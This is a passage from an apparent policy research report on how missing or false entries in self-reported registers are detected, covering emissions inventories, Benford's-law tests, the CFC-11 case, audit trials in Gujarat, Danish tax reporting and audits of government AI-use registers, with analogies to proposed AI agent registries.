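The number of undeclared stocks found is not enough to estimate how many are missing from a registry, because nobody knows the chance of finding each one. Suppose ten are found over ten years. If each missing stock had a 10% chance of discovery each year, about 65% would be found in that time, and there were probably about 15 to begin with. If the yearly chance was 1%, only about 10% would be found, and there were probably about 105. More searching also produces more finds, as at NIH in 2014, so the count may rise only because people have started to look.

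Stocks found by accident tend to have been forgotten rather than hidden, because ordinary staff can open a forgotten box and have no reason to keep quiet about it. Someone who hides a stock chooses a place that few people visit, and those who know about it have reasons to say nothing, so finding it may take a defector, a new government or an inspector with the right to enter. Reedley is an exception, since a hose led to the discovery of a man living under a false name, and the Las Vegas samples were found because people fell ill.

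These are also only a few notorious cases, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of missing entries each cause explains. Concealment and neglect both look rarer than they are, because well-hidden stocks may never come to light and harmless omissions seldom make the news.

AI agents would probably follow a similar pattern. An operator may notice a forgotten agent on a bill, but a hidden one is most likely to be discovered through an informant, a seized computer or harm to someone else.

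## Reported emissions compared with measurements

Too few undeclared stocks come to light by accident to show how much a register is missing. Emissions are easier to check, because an instrument that a factory does not control can detect emissions the factory leaves out of its reports. Researchers have compared several self-reported emissions registers with measurements from such instruments, and in some cases they could estimate how much operators had left out.

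Comparisons of reported emissions with measurements have to allow for other sources. Suppose a monitor near a group of factories reads 10 units of a pollutant, 6 from the factories and 4 from traffic. If the factories halve their emissions and report this accurately, the reading falls to 7, a drop of 30%. A researcher who ignored the traffic would wrongly conclude that the factories had exaggerated the cut.

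### US factories and government monitors

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant must report if it has ten or more employees and makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year it files one form per chemical, stating how much it released to air, water and land. In 1999, about 23,000 plants reported releasing a total of more than 2.3 billion pounds, roughly 40% less than in 1988 (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*).

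Currie and Schmieder point out that the missing plants Brehm and Hamilton studied in Minnesota polluted so little that adding them barely changed the totals. The accuracy of the totals therefore depends mostly on what the larger plants report, and the EPA does not require them to measure their emissions. Many estimate them using emission factors, which are the average amounts that an industrial process is supposed to give off. Most of these factors are decades old, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

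During the 1990s, plants reported that their air emissions had fallen by 48%. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own monitors. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), the comparison covered 12 air pollutants and used more than 5,000 monitoring stations and the reports of plants within 50 kilometres of them. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as the plants had reported. The differences were most serious for lead and nitric acid, which, according to Long and colleagues, were also the two chemicals on the list that people considered most dangerous.

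Other evidence from the period is more favourable to the plants. Currie and Schmieder cite a 1998 audit by Natan and Miller of plants whose reported releases had changed a lot. It found that changes in operations and production explained more than 90% of the reductions, so most of the decline was probably real. They also cite 2007 research that found systematic under-reporting by the aluminium industry. Both findings can be right, because poor reporting by one industry, or of two chemicals, can have little effect on a total that covers hundreds of chemicals.

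### Benford's law

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the digits in the reports. In many large sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This regularity is Benford's law, after the physicist Frank Benford, who described it in 1938. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

A plant whose releases grow by 10% a year roughly illustrates why. Its releases take more than seven years to rise from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds but only about one year to rise from 9,000 to 10,000, so the figure begins with 1 for far longer than with 9.

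People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 plants file reports, and 200 of them make up a figure whose first digit is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9:

| First digit | Expected if all 1,000 are genuine | Expected if 200 are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 263 |
| 2 | 176 | 163 |
| 3 | 125 | 122 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 |
| 5 | 79 | 85 |
| 6 | 67 | 76 |
| 7 | 58 | 69 |
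| 8 | 51 | 63 |
| 9 | 46 | 59 |

The number of genuine reports beginning with 1 would typically vary by about 15 by chance. A count of 263 is 38 below the number expected from genuine reports, so an auditor would have good reason to look further. If only 50 plants invented their figures, the expected count would be about 291, which an auditor could not distinguish from ordinary variation. The test therefore detects invented figures only when many plants submit them.

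Benford's law also misleads when the numbers cover a narrow range. If every plant in a group releases between 300 and 900 pounds, none of their reports will begin with 1, however honest they are. The law did not apply to Joe Biden's 2020 vote counts in Chicago, because precincts rarely have more than a few thousand votes or fewer than several dozen, but some people treated the poor fit as a sign of fraud. De Marchi and Hamilton guarded against this problem by checking the monitor readings first. Where higher first digits were steadily rarer in the readings, they expected the same of the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the pattern, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates. The cause could be dishonesty, but careless rounding and guesswork also distort digits.

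The test also cannot detect an error that changes every report by the same proportion. If all 1,000 plants reported half of what they released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, just as they would if the plants switched from pounds to kilograms.

A cluster of reports at a legal limit is another sign of altered numbers. About 50,000 US water systems report their own lead levels to the EPA, and those above the federal threshold of 0.015 milligrams per litre must take costly steps and notify the public. UMass Amherst describes a study which found that, before the 2016 state of emergency over lead in Flint, Michigan, about 3% of medium-sized systems reported a figure rounded exactly to that threshold. After Flint, the clusters almost disappeared. The researchers could infer from the pattern that some figures were suspect, but not how much lead was in the water.

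Beijing's official air quality data contained suspiciously few days just over the limit for a "Blue Sky Day", a politically important target, and too many just under it. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* reports that data from the US Embassy's own monitor had no such gap, which strengthens the inference that the official figures were manipulated. The official figures began to fit Benford's law after the city changed its measurements at the end of 2012.

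### Why the factory studies disagree

Later research on the TRI was more reassuring. A 2001 EPA rule required many more plants to report their lead. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to compare reports from before and after the rule, and found that accuracy had improved significantly. They had expected the opposite, because the rule made lead more expensive to deal with while the chance of an audit and the likely penalty both seem to have fallen. They attribute the improvement to plants investing in staff and procedures to meet the new requirements, and to greater public awareness of the dangers of lead.

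The rule also lowered the quantity of lead at which a plant had to report. This brought in smaller plants and widened the range of the figures, which may have improved the fit to Benford's law, since the law works better on a wide range. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the change in which plants reported rather than from more careful reporting.

Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, tested whether reported total releases at 7,684 sites in areas with a history of floods followed Benford's Law. The first digits, the second digits and the first two digits together all fitted it closely. The researchers concluded that the register had no widespread errors or manipulation, but cautioned that the test did not confirm any individual figure.

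The three results are compatible because the researchers tested different things. De Marchi and Hamilton examined 1990s reports one chemical at a time and found two chemicals with inaccurate reports. Zahran and colleagues found that reporting for one of the two had improved after 2001. Osiecki and colleagues added all the chemicals together, so false reports about a single chemical could go undetected among honest reports about the rest.

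Their test would also miss the error that campaigners worry about most. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Who's Counting?* argues that the TRI "dramatically underestimates" the toxic pollution from petrochemical plants. ProPublica reports that in 2004 environmental groups put the true releases of certain carcinogens at four to five times the reported amount, and that in 2006 the EPA's inspector general found that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries. If all the plants in an industry follow their instructions but use a factor that is half what it should be, every report will be wrong and the digits will still look normal, so only measuring the emissions would reveal the error.

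### Errors that make a plant look worse

Operators sometimes misreport to their own disadvantage. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The EPA assumed that about a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, and ProPublica's reporters at first thought they had found one of the worst pollution hot spots in the country.

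But in 2016 the same plant had told Oregon's environmental agency that it had released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium. The state checks the calculations behind each figure, and five air quality scientists confirmed the lower number for ProPublica. Boeing had reached the higher number by counting all the chromium materials it bought, forgetting that most of them ended up on its aircraft or in its filters. EPA staff had already asked the plant whether its data were accurate, and the plant had said they were.

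ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% found errors. That figure can't be used as the error rate for the whole register, because the reporters chose plants with alarming figures, and a plant that overstates its emissions by mistake is more likely to look alarming. Companies are also more willing to correct figures that make them look bad. Still, the result shows that an alarming entry in a self-reported register may be a clerical mistake, which matters if officials use the entries to decide whom to inspect.

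The reporting form caused some of the trouble because it combines hexavalent chromium with a type of chromium that is not a known carcinogen, so a plant that released no hexavalent chromium had no way to report that. The published figures can also become inaccurate after operators have filed them. In 2019 the EPA's inspector general warned that people looking up releases from public sewage works would not always find accurate or consistent data, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

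### The banned gas that nobody reported

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for almost all uses by 2010, and they report their production to the United Nations. Manufacturers had used one of these gases, CFC-11, mainly to make insulating foam. By 2006, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but less each year.

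The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used measurements from remote stations around the world to work out what emissions would produce this change.

Round numbers show how emissions affect the rate at which CFC-11 declines in the atmosphere. The atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tonnes, and about one part in 57.5, or some 96,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If people emit 54,000 tonnes a year, the total falls by 42,000 tonnes, or 0.8%. If they emit 67,000 tonnes, it falls by only 29,000, or 0.5%. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model to calculate these two levels of emissions, the first for 2002–2012 and the second for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes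 a year, give or take 5,000.

The location of the CFC-11 provided a separate check. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and air takes time to cross the equator, so new emissions should widen the gap in concentration between north and south. That gap grew by 50%. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 concentrations also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that arrive from eastern Asia in autumn, which they had not done before 2013.

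Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Winds in the upper atmosphere had changed, which in their models could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Demolishing old buildings would release CFC-11 from foam, but slowly, and US emissions had been falling even though the country had used a great deal of the chemical. To explain the figures, the share leaking from old foam each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

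Stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, had recorded bigger spikes in CFC-11 since 2013 whenever polluted air passed over them. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather data to trace the air backwards and estimate where the gas had entered it. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the share at around 60%.

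The stations could not trace the emissions to a particular factory. Rigby told Eos that a signal becomes more diffuse the further it travels from its source. The campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, says that its own investigation on the ground the year before had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, most of them in the same area. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* says the motive may have been a tighter supply of a legal substitute from 2013.

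Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before 2013, which probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, had risen in the same region and then fallen a year or two earlier than CFC-11 emissions. This suggests that companies there had been making CFC-11 as well as using it. Up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 may still be in foam that will leak for years.

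The discovery depended partly on luck. According to Dialogue Earth, if the sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa, no station would have been close enough to locate them. A large part of the global rise has still not been traced to a location.

The treaty lets factories produce CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals if they use them up entirely, but some of this gas escapes. A scientist who finds CFCs in the air must therefore estimate how much comes from old equipment and permitted production before attributing any to a violation. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* attempts such an estimate and suggests that unreported production of this kind has grown.

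### Sulphur dioxide and methane from above

In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants, with the strictest limits in "key regions" that include the areas around Beijing and Shanghai. Monitors in the plants' own chimneys then recorded lower concentrations. A 2018 paper by Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which can be taken without access to the plants. Outside the key regions, the satellite data broadly agreed with the plants' readings. Inside them, where the plants had reported the largest improvements, the satellite did not detect a matching fall.

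The pattern is consistent with concealment, since the doubtful reports came from the plants under the most pressure. The evidence is weaker than in the CFC-11 case because a satellite measures sulphur dioxide in the whole column of air over an area many kilometres across, not at the chimney, so its readings combine every source in that area. In 2017, Chinese courts had already begun to treat tampering with automatic pollution monitors as a crime.

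Aerial surveys of six oil and gas regions in the United States found methane emissions about three times as high as the government's inventory estimate. Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported this in 2024, based on nearly a million measurements of wells, pipelines and other equipment. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of the emissions from all well sites.

Reported emissions can be too low even when operators report in good faith. The official inventory relies heavily on average emissions per piece of equipment, and averages from small samples tend to miss rare, very large leaks. Suppose 990 sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour and another 10 each leak 200, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. An engineer who measures 30 sites at random has about a 74% chance of including none of the ten, and would then estimate the total at 1,000 kilograms an hour,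 about a third of the true amount.

After years of such findings, the EPA revised its rules in 2024 to make oil and gas companies count very large leaks separately. It also set up a programme that let approved outsiders with aircraft or satellite data notify the agency of these leaks. In September 2025, under a new administration, the agency proposed suspending most of the industry's emissions reports until 2034. If companies stop filing, there will be no reports to check against outside measurements, although the measurements will still be useful as estimates.

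### What has to leave a trace

All of these checks depend on a physical trace that the operator cannot hide. CFC-11 was unusually easy to check because it has no natural source, it stays in the air for decades, and other countries ran the stations that measured it. A company in Shandong could falsify its paperwork, but that would not change the measurements on Jeju. Methane is harder to attribute because cattle and wetlands also release it, and aircraft have to fly close to each site.

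Outside measurements can detect only substances that escape. They could not have found the smallpox vials in the cold room at NIH, because the vials gave nothing off. Air stations also could not have detected CFC-11 that a company had made but not yet released. An AI agent emits no gas, so any comparable check would have to use the records that other companies keep of its activity.

Where emissions leave a measurable trace, measurements can show what share of them a register covers, which audits of existing entries cannot. If plants in a region report 40 tonnes of a gas and measurements show that 100 tonnes came from there, the register covers 40% of emissions by weight. The missing 60 tonnes could have come from one plant or a hundred. Measurements seldom show which, except where an aircraft passes directly over a single site, so someone still has to inspect the plants.

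## Experiments that changed how reports were checked

Outside measurements can show how much operators leave out of their reports, but not which checks would make them report more accurately. Researchers can test this by changing the checks for some operators and comparing them with operators whose checks stay the same. If a lottery decides who gets the new checks, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference between them is probably due to the checks. The most informative studies of this kind concern factory pollution and income tax.

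### Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 a court ordered the plants most likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

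Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

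The researchers and the board ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, starting in 2009. A lottery left 240 of them under the old rules and put 233 under new ones, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
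- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with true pollution in both groups. For airborne particles, they looked at how many readings fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

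| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeated readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants at plants under the old rules, about 557 of every 1,000 repeated readings were within the limit, but the auditors had reported about 845 within it. The difference, 288 false passes per 1,000, fell to about 54 under the new rules, a drop of roughly 80%. Under the old rules, auditors also made some very clean plants look worse by reporting them just under the limit, probably because writing down a standard figure was cheaper than measuring a low one.

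In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants cut the most. The board threatened closure or cut off the power or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than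 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. As the theory of self-reporting predicts, accurate reports changed what plants did only where they were likely to lead to severe penalties.

The reform mainly removed concealment, one of the four causes of under-reporting, along with some laziness. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Both figures are tentative, and the cost includes pollution equipment that plants installed, so the checking alone cost less.

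The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so there is no comparison group for the bonus alone.

In a second trial at the same time, the board doubled the number of visits to some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. The same four economists reported in 2018 that these plants obeyed the limits only slightly more often. Inspectors using their own judgement had already been visiting the worst polluters, and random visits found fewer of them. Random checks are the right way to estimate an error rate or keep an auditor honest, but they can be a poor way to find the worst offenders.

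### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat visits in 2012, but the changes needed the High Court's consent and did not take effect until 2015. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors' work would be double-checked. New software has since assigned auditors at random across the state.

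The repeat visits had not begun by 2019. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that officials were still only reading through the audit reports. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suspects that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors prevented the visits.

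Gujarat therefore dropped the part that could expose a false reading. Duflo and colleagues had argued that the parts depended on one another, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of a repeat visit could skip the measurements and still take a bribe from the plant. The 80% reduction came from the full package and may not apply to the system Gujarat now runs. 3ie reports no later measurement of accuracy. It adds that the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing, so plants there still certify their own compliance once a year.

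### Taking the figures out of officials' hands in China

Gujarat has also tried replacing the person who reports with a machine, using devices in factory chimneys that send continuous readings to the board. J-PAL describes a trial in Surat in which half of 344 factories with such devices joined a market for emission permits and cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others. But both groups had the devices, so the trial measured the effect of the market and provides little evidence about automatic reporting.

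China offers better evidence. City authorities there used to handle air quality readings themselves, and city leaders' careers depended partly on the results. During the 2010s the government automated the monitoring, on different days in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch. The dates were not chosen at random, but a city's air does not usually change abruptly on the day its monitoring is automated. A sudden jump in the figures on that day, repeated in many cities, must therefore come mostly from the reporting.

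Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. A city that had reported 100 would have reported 135 for the same air, so the old figures were about 26% too low. Differences between instruments may explain some of the gap, so the 35% may overstate dishonesty. After the switch, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures had led them to underestimate the danger.

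Automation stopped officials from controlling the numbers directly, but they could still change the air around the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near monitoring stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. As safeguards, each firm looked after cities scattered across the country, no firm ran all the stations in a typical province, and the central ministry paid the firms. But a city could still buy other goods and services from the firm that ran its stations.

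After the change, cities were 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given a contract to their own monitoring firms, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite readings stayed the same. Officials also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station than against those further away.

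Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform. A figure above 100% would mean the reports ended up worse than before the reform. The estimate is rough because satellites measure ground-level pollution imprecisely and cities chose when to sign. A monitoring firm might also have lowered its readings earlier in the hope of winning a contract, which would make the measured effect too small.

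Central payment failed in China because it covered only one of the ways a company could pay its auditor. A factory in Gujarat could influence its assigned auditor in the same way, for instance by hiring the auditor for unrelated engineering work. Companies that sell software to AI operators would face the same temptation to be lenient if they also audited the operators' registry entries.

### Danish taxpayers

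Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most of what people earn directly to the tax authority. Only the taxpayer reports the rest, such as income from their own business. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to study tax evasion in a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them that they might be audited.

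The audits showed that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that only they reported, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. A later version puts the second figure at 41.6%. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall rate of evasion was low:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Self-reported income made up only a twentieth of total income but accounted for almost nine tenths of the evasion. Danes appear honest on average mainly because they have few chances to cheat. If an employer has already told the tax authority what someone earned, a false figure is almost certain to be caught, whereas a plumber paid in cash faces only a small risk of an audit.

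The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker than the rest of the study, because third-party reporting was not assigned at random. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in their attitude to tax, and their income is harder to calculate, so some of the 37% may be honest error. Auditors also miss some hidden cash, so the true rate could be higher. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

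The estimated effects of the audits and letters do come from random assignment. People the authority had audited declared more self-reported income the following year, probably because they now thought another audit more likely. Letters also increased self-reported income, and did so more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Neither had much effect on income that third parties reported, which needed almost no correction.

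Third-party reporting addresses more of the four causes than the other checks do. It gives the tax authority the figure directly, so concealment is pointless, and it also catches people who forgot a source of income or did not know it was taxable. The main cost falls on employers and banks, which have to send in records they already hold. A warning letter costs little more than the postage, but it works only if people believe that audits will follow.

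### Comparing the checks

The studies measured different things, so their results can only be ranked roughly:

| Check | Measured effect | Cause it mainly removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties report the same fact (Denmark) | 0.3% of income undeclared, against 37% where only the taxpayer reported | Concealment, and some ignorance and forgetting | Falls on employers and banks |
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors with repeat visits (Gujarat) | False passes fell by about 80% | Concealment | About $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment |
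| Automatic monitors (China) | Reported pollution rose by 35% | Concealment | Equipment and upkeep at nearly 1,500 stations |
| Past audits and warning letters (Denmark) | People declared more self-reported income | Concealment, and possibly honest error | High for audits, very low for letters |
| Twice as many inspections, the extra ones at random (Gujarat) | Plants obeyed limits slightly more often | Little change | Inspectors' time |

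Checks worked best where people with something to hide had the least control over the information. Danish taxpayers cannot edit what their employer sends. Plants in the Gujarat trial could still deal with their auditor, but they could not choose or dismiss one, and someone they didn't know might repeat the auditor's reading. Threatening people who still controlled their own figures worked less well. Denmark's 37% was measured among taxpayers who already knew that the authority could audit them.

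The Gujarat trial gives the strongest causal evidence, because a lottery decided which plants faced the new rules and someone remeasured the pollution. Third-party reporting ranks first if only the size of the gap counts. Automatic monitoring could rank higher or lower, depending on who maintains the machines. In the cities that Fisman and colleagues studied, the accuracy of the figures depended on the business relations of the firm running the stations, which sensors cannot detect.

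None of these studies tested clearer definitions or ways of making people aware of their duty to report. Ignorance of that duty seems to have caused many of the gaps in the chemical registers.

### Operators the authority already knew

The ranking applies to operators the authority could already find. The Chinese government had built the monitoring stations itself, and the Danish sample consisted of people who filed tax returns. Both cases therefore concern the correctness of reports from known parties, not coverage.

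The Gujarat experiment came closer to a coverage problem, because the board had no definitive list of the plants that had to submit an audit. The researchers began with 2,771 plants that the board classed as small or medium-sized and potentially heavy polluters. They picked out 633 that seemed to need an audit, then removed 160 of these after collecting more detail. Some of the remaining 473 did not file because they had closed or changed their products, claimed to be exempt, or took the risk.

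The new rules made no clear difference to this:

| Year | Plants that filed, old rules | Plants that filed, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 74% | 70% |
| 2010 | 64% | 70% |

Chance could easily explain both differences. The trial therefore left a gap that better auditors could not close, because some plants did not file reports. Suppose 70% of plants file and 29% of the readings in their reports are false passes. If everything else is accurate, the board has accurate information on about 50% of what it should know (0.70 × 0.71). Cutting the false passes to 5% raises this to about 66%, but even perfect auditors could not raise it above 70%. Some of the missing plants may have been rightly exempt, so the real limit was probably higher.

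Emissions fell less among plants that filed reports than among all plants in the trial, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old rules tended not to file. Stricter checks on registry entries could make such omissions more common, because an operator with something to hide gains more by staying off the list when its entry is likely to be properly tested.

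Third-party reporting is the only check in the ranking that could plausibly reveal an unlisted operator. An employer's report identifies an employee even if that person files no return, and a company that supplies an AI model could likewise identify customers who had never registered an agent. The Danish study could not measure how often third-party reports reveal people who never filed, because its sample included only people who had already filed.

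## Audits of registers and disclosure duties for AI systems

Several governments already keep lists of AI systems, and auditors have checked some of these lists. Most of the listed systems are not agents, and most of their operators are public bodies. But the lists work much as the proposed agent registries would, because operators decide for themselves what counts as AI, how risky a system is and when to update an entry.

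### Public registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government launched a public Algorithm Register in early 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used, and published the results in October 2024. The organisations listed 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

Organisations did not have to register every system, so that 5% does not measure the register's coverage. The 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using, which leaves at most 125 in regular use. If all 22 registered systems were among those, the register covered about 18% of them.

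The 433 systems were also self-reported, so the court was checking one self-reported list against another. An organisation that had forgotten a system, or did not know that a supplier had built AI into its software, would have left it off both. According to the court's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer), a few organisations were not sure whether they were using systems of a kind that EU law was about to prohibit, so they had probably not found all their ordinary systems either.

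The register has since grown to 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 on 1 January 2025, the Dutch government told parliament that year. In other answers, the government said all ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The 1,000 is not comparable with the 433, because the register also includes entries from local authorities and algorithms that are not AI.

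Britain's register started even more slowly. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe tools that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions about them. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had published a record since the announcement and that the register held only nine. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025. Some departments may have had records ready and published them only after the press coverage.

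The National Audit Office surveyed 87 British government bodies in autumn 2023, and 37% of them, about 32, said they had already deployed AI. A year later, the register held nine records. Some of the 32 may have had only internal tools, which need no record, so the gap does not prove that 23 bodies broke the rules.

### Counting AI in the US government

A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their AI "use cases", the particular tasks they use AI for, and Congress wrote the duty into law in 2022. Agencies publish an inventory each year under instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

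GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Three reported no AI, and the other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave full information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in development, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI.

The 15 out of 20 are agencies with at least one fault, so the figure doesn't show how many entries were faulty. The 20 agencies listed about 60 uses each on average. If only 2% of all entries were faulty, and the faults fell at random, the chance that an inventory of 60 had at least one would be:

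1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70

Inventories with 2% of their entries faulty could therefore produce a result close to GAO's. But the actual share may have been much higher, because some inventories lacked required fields.

GAO asked all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had done so, but GAO found that gaps remained. In a separate 2024 review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the uses it listed were AI. One of the inventory's two cybersecurity entries was not.

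The inventories have since grown quickly. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to the think tank Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies certainly used more AI, but OMB also clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, and nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. Nobody can reliably separate growth in use from changes in reporting, partly because some agencies give their entries no fixed identifier for tracking a use from year to year.

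### Uses missing from the inventories

GAO has looked for missing AI uses inside two agencies. The first was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 62 entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no expected benefit listed, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development.

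GAO also found AI that was missing from the inventory. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, but officials had not known that the company used AI to do it. The IRS's criminal investigators had left out several AI tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. They told GAO that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing the tools might have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses to the inventory.

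The IRS's list may still be missing some AI uses. About 80% of the listed uses involved some contracting, yet by May 2025 the IRS had not reviewed all its existing contracts for AI. An official who had tried keyword searches thought they would work, but procurement officials warned that they could miss some uses, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. The FBI similarly told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that vendors may build AI into products in ways that a buyer cannot verify. Companies that buy software containing agents would have the same problem.

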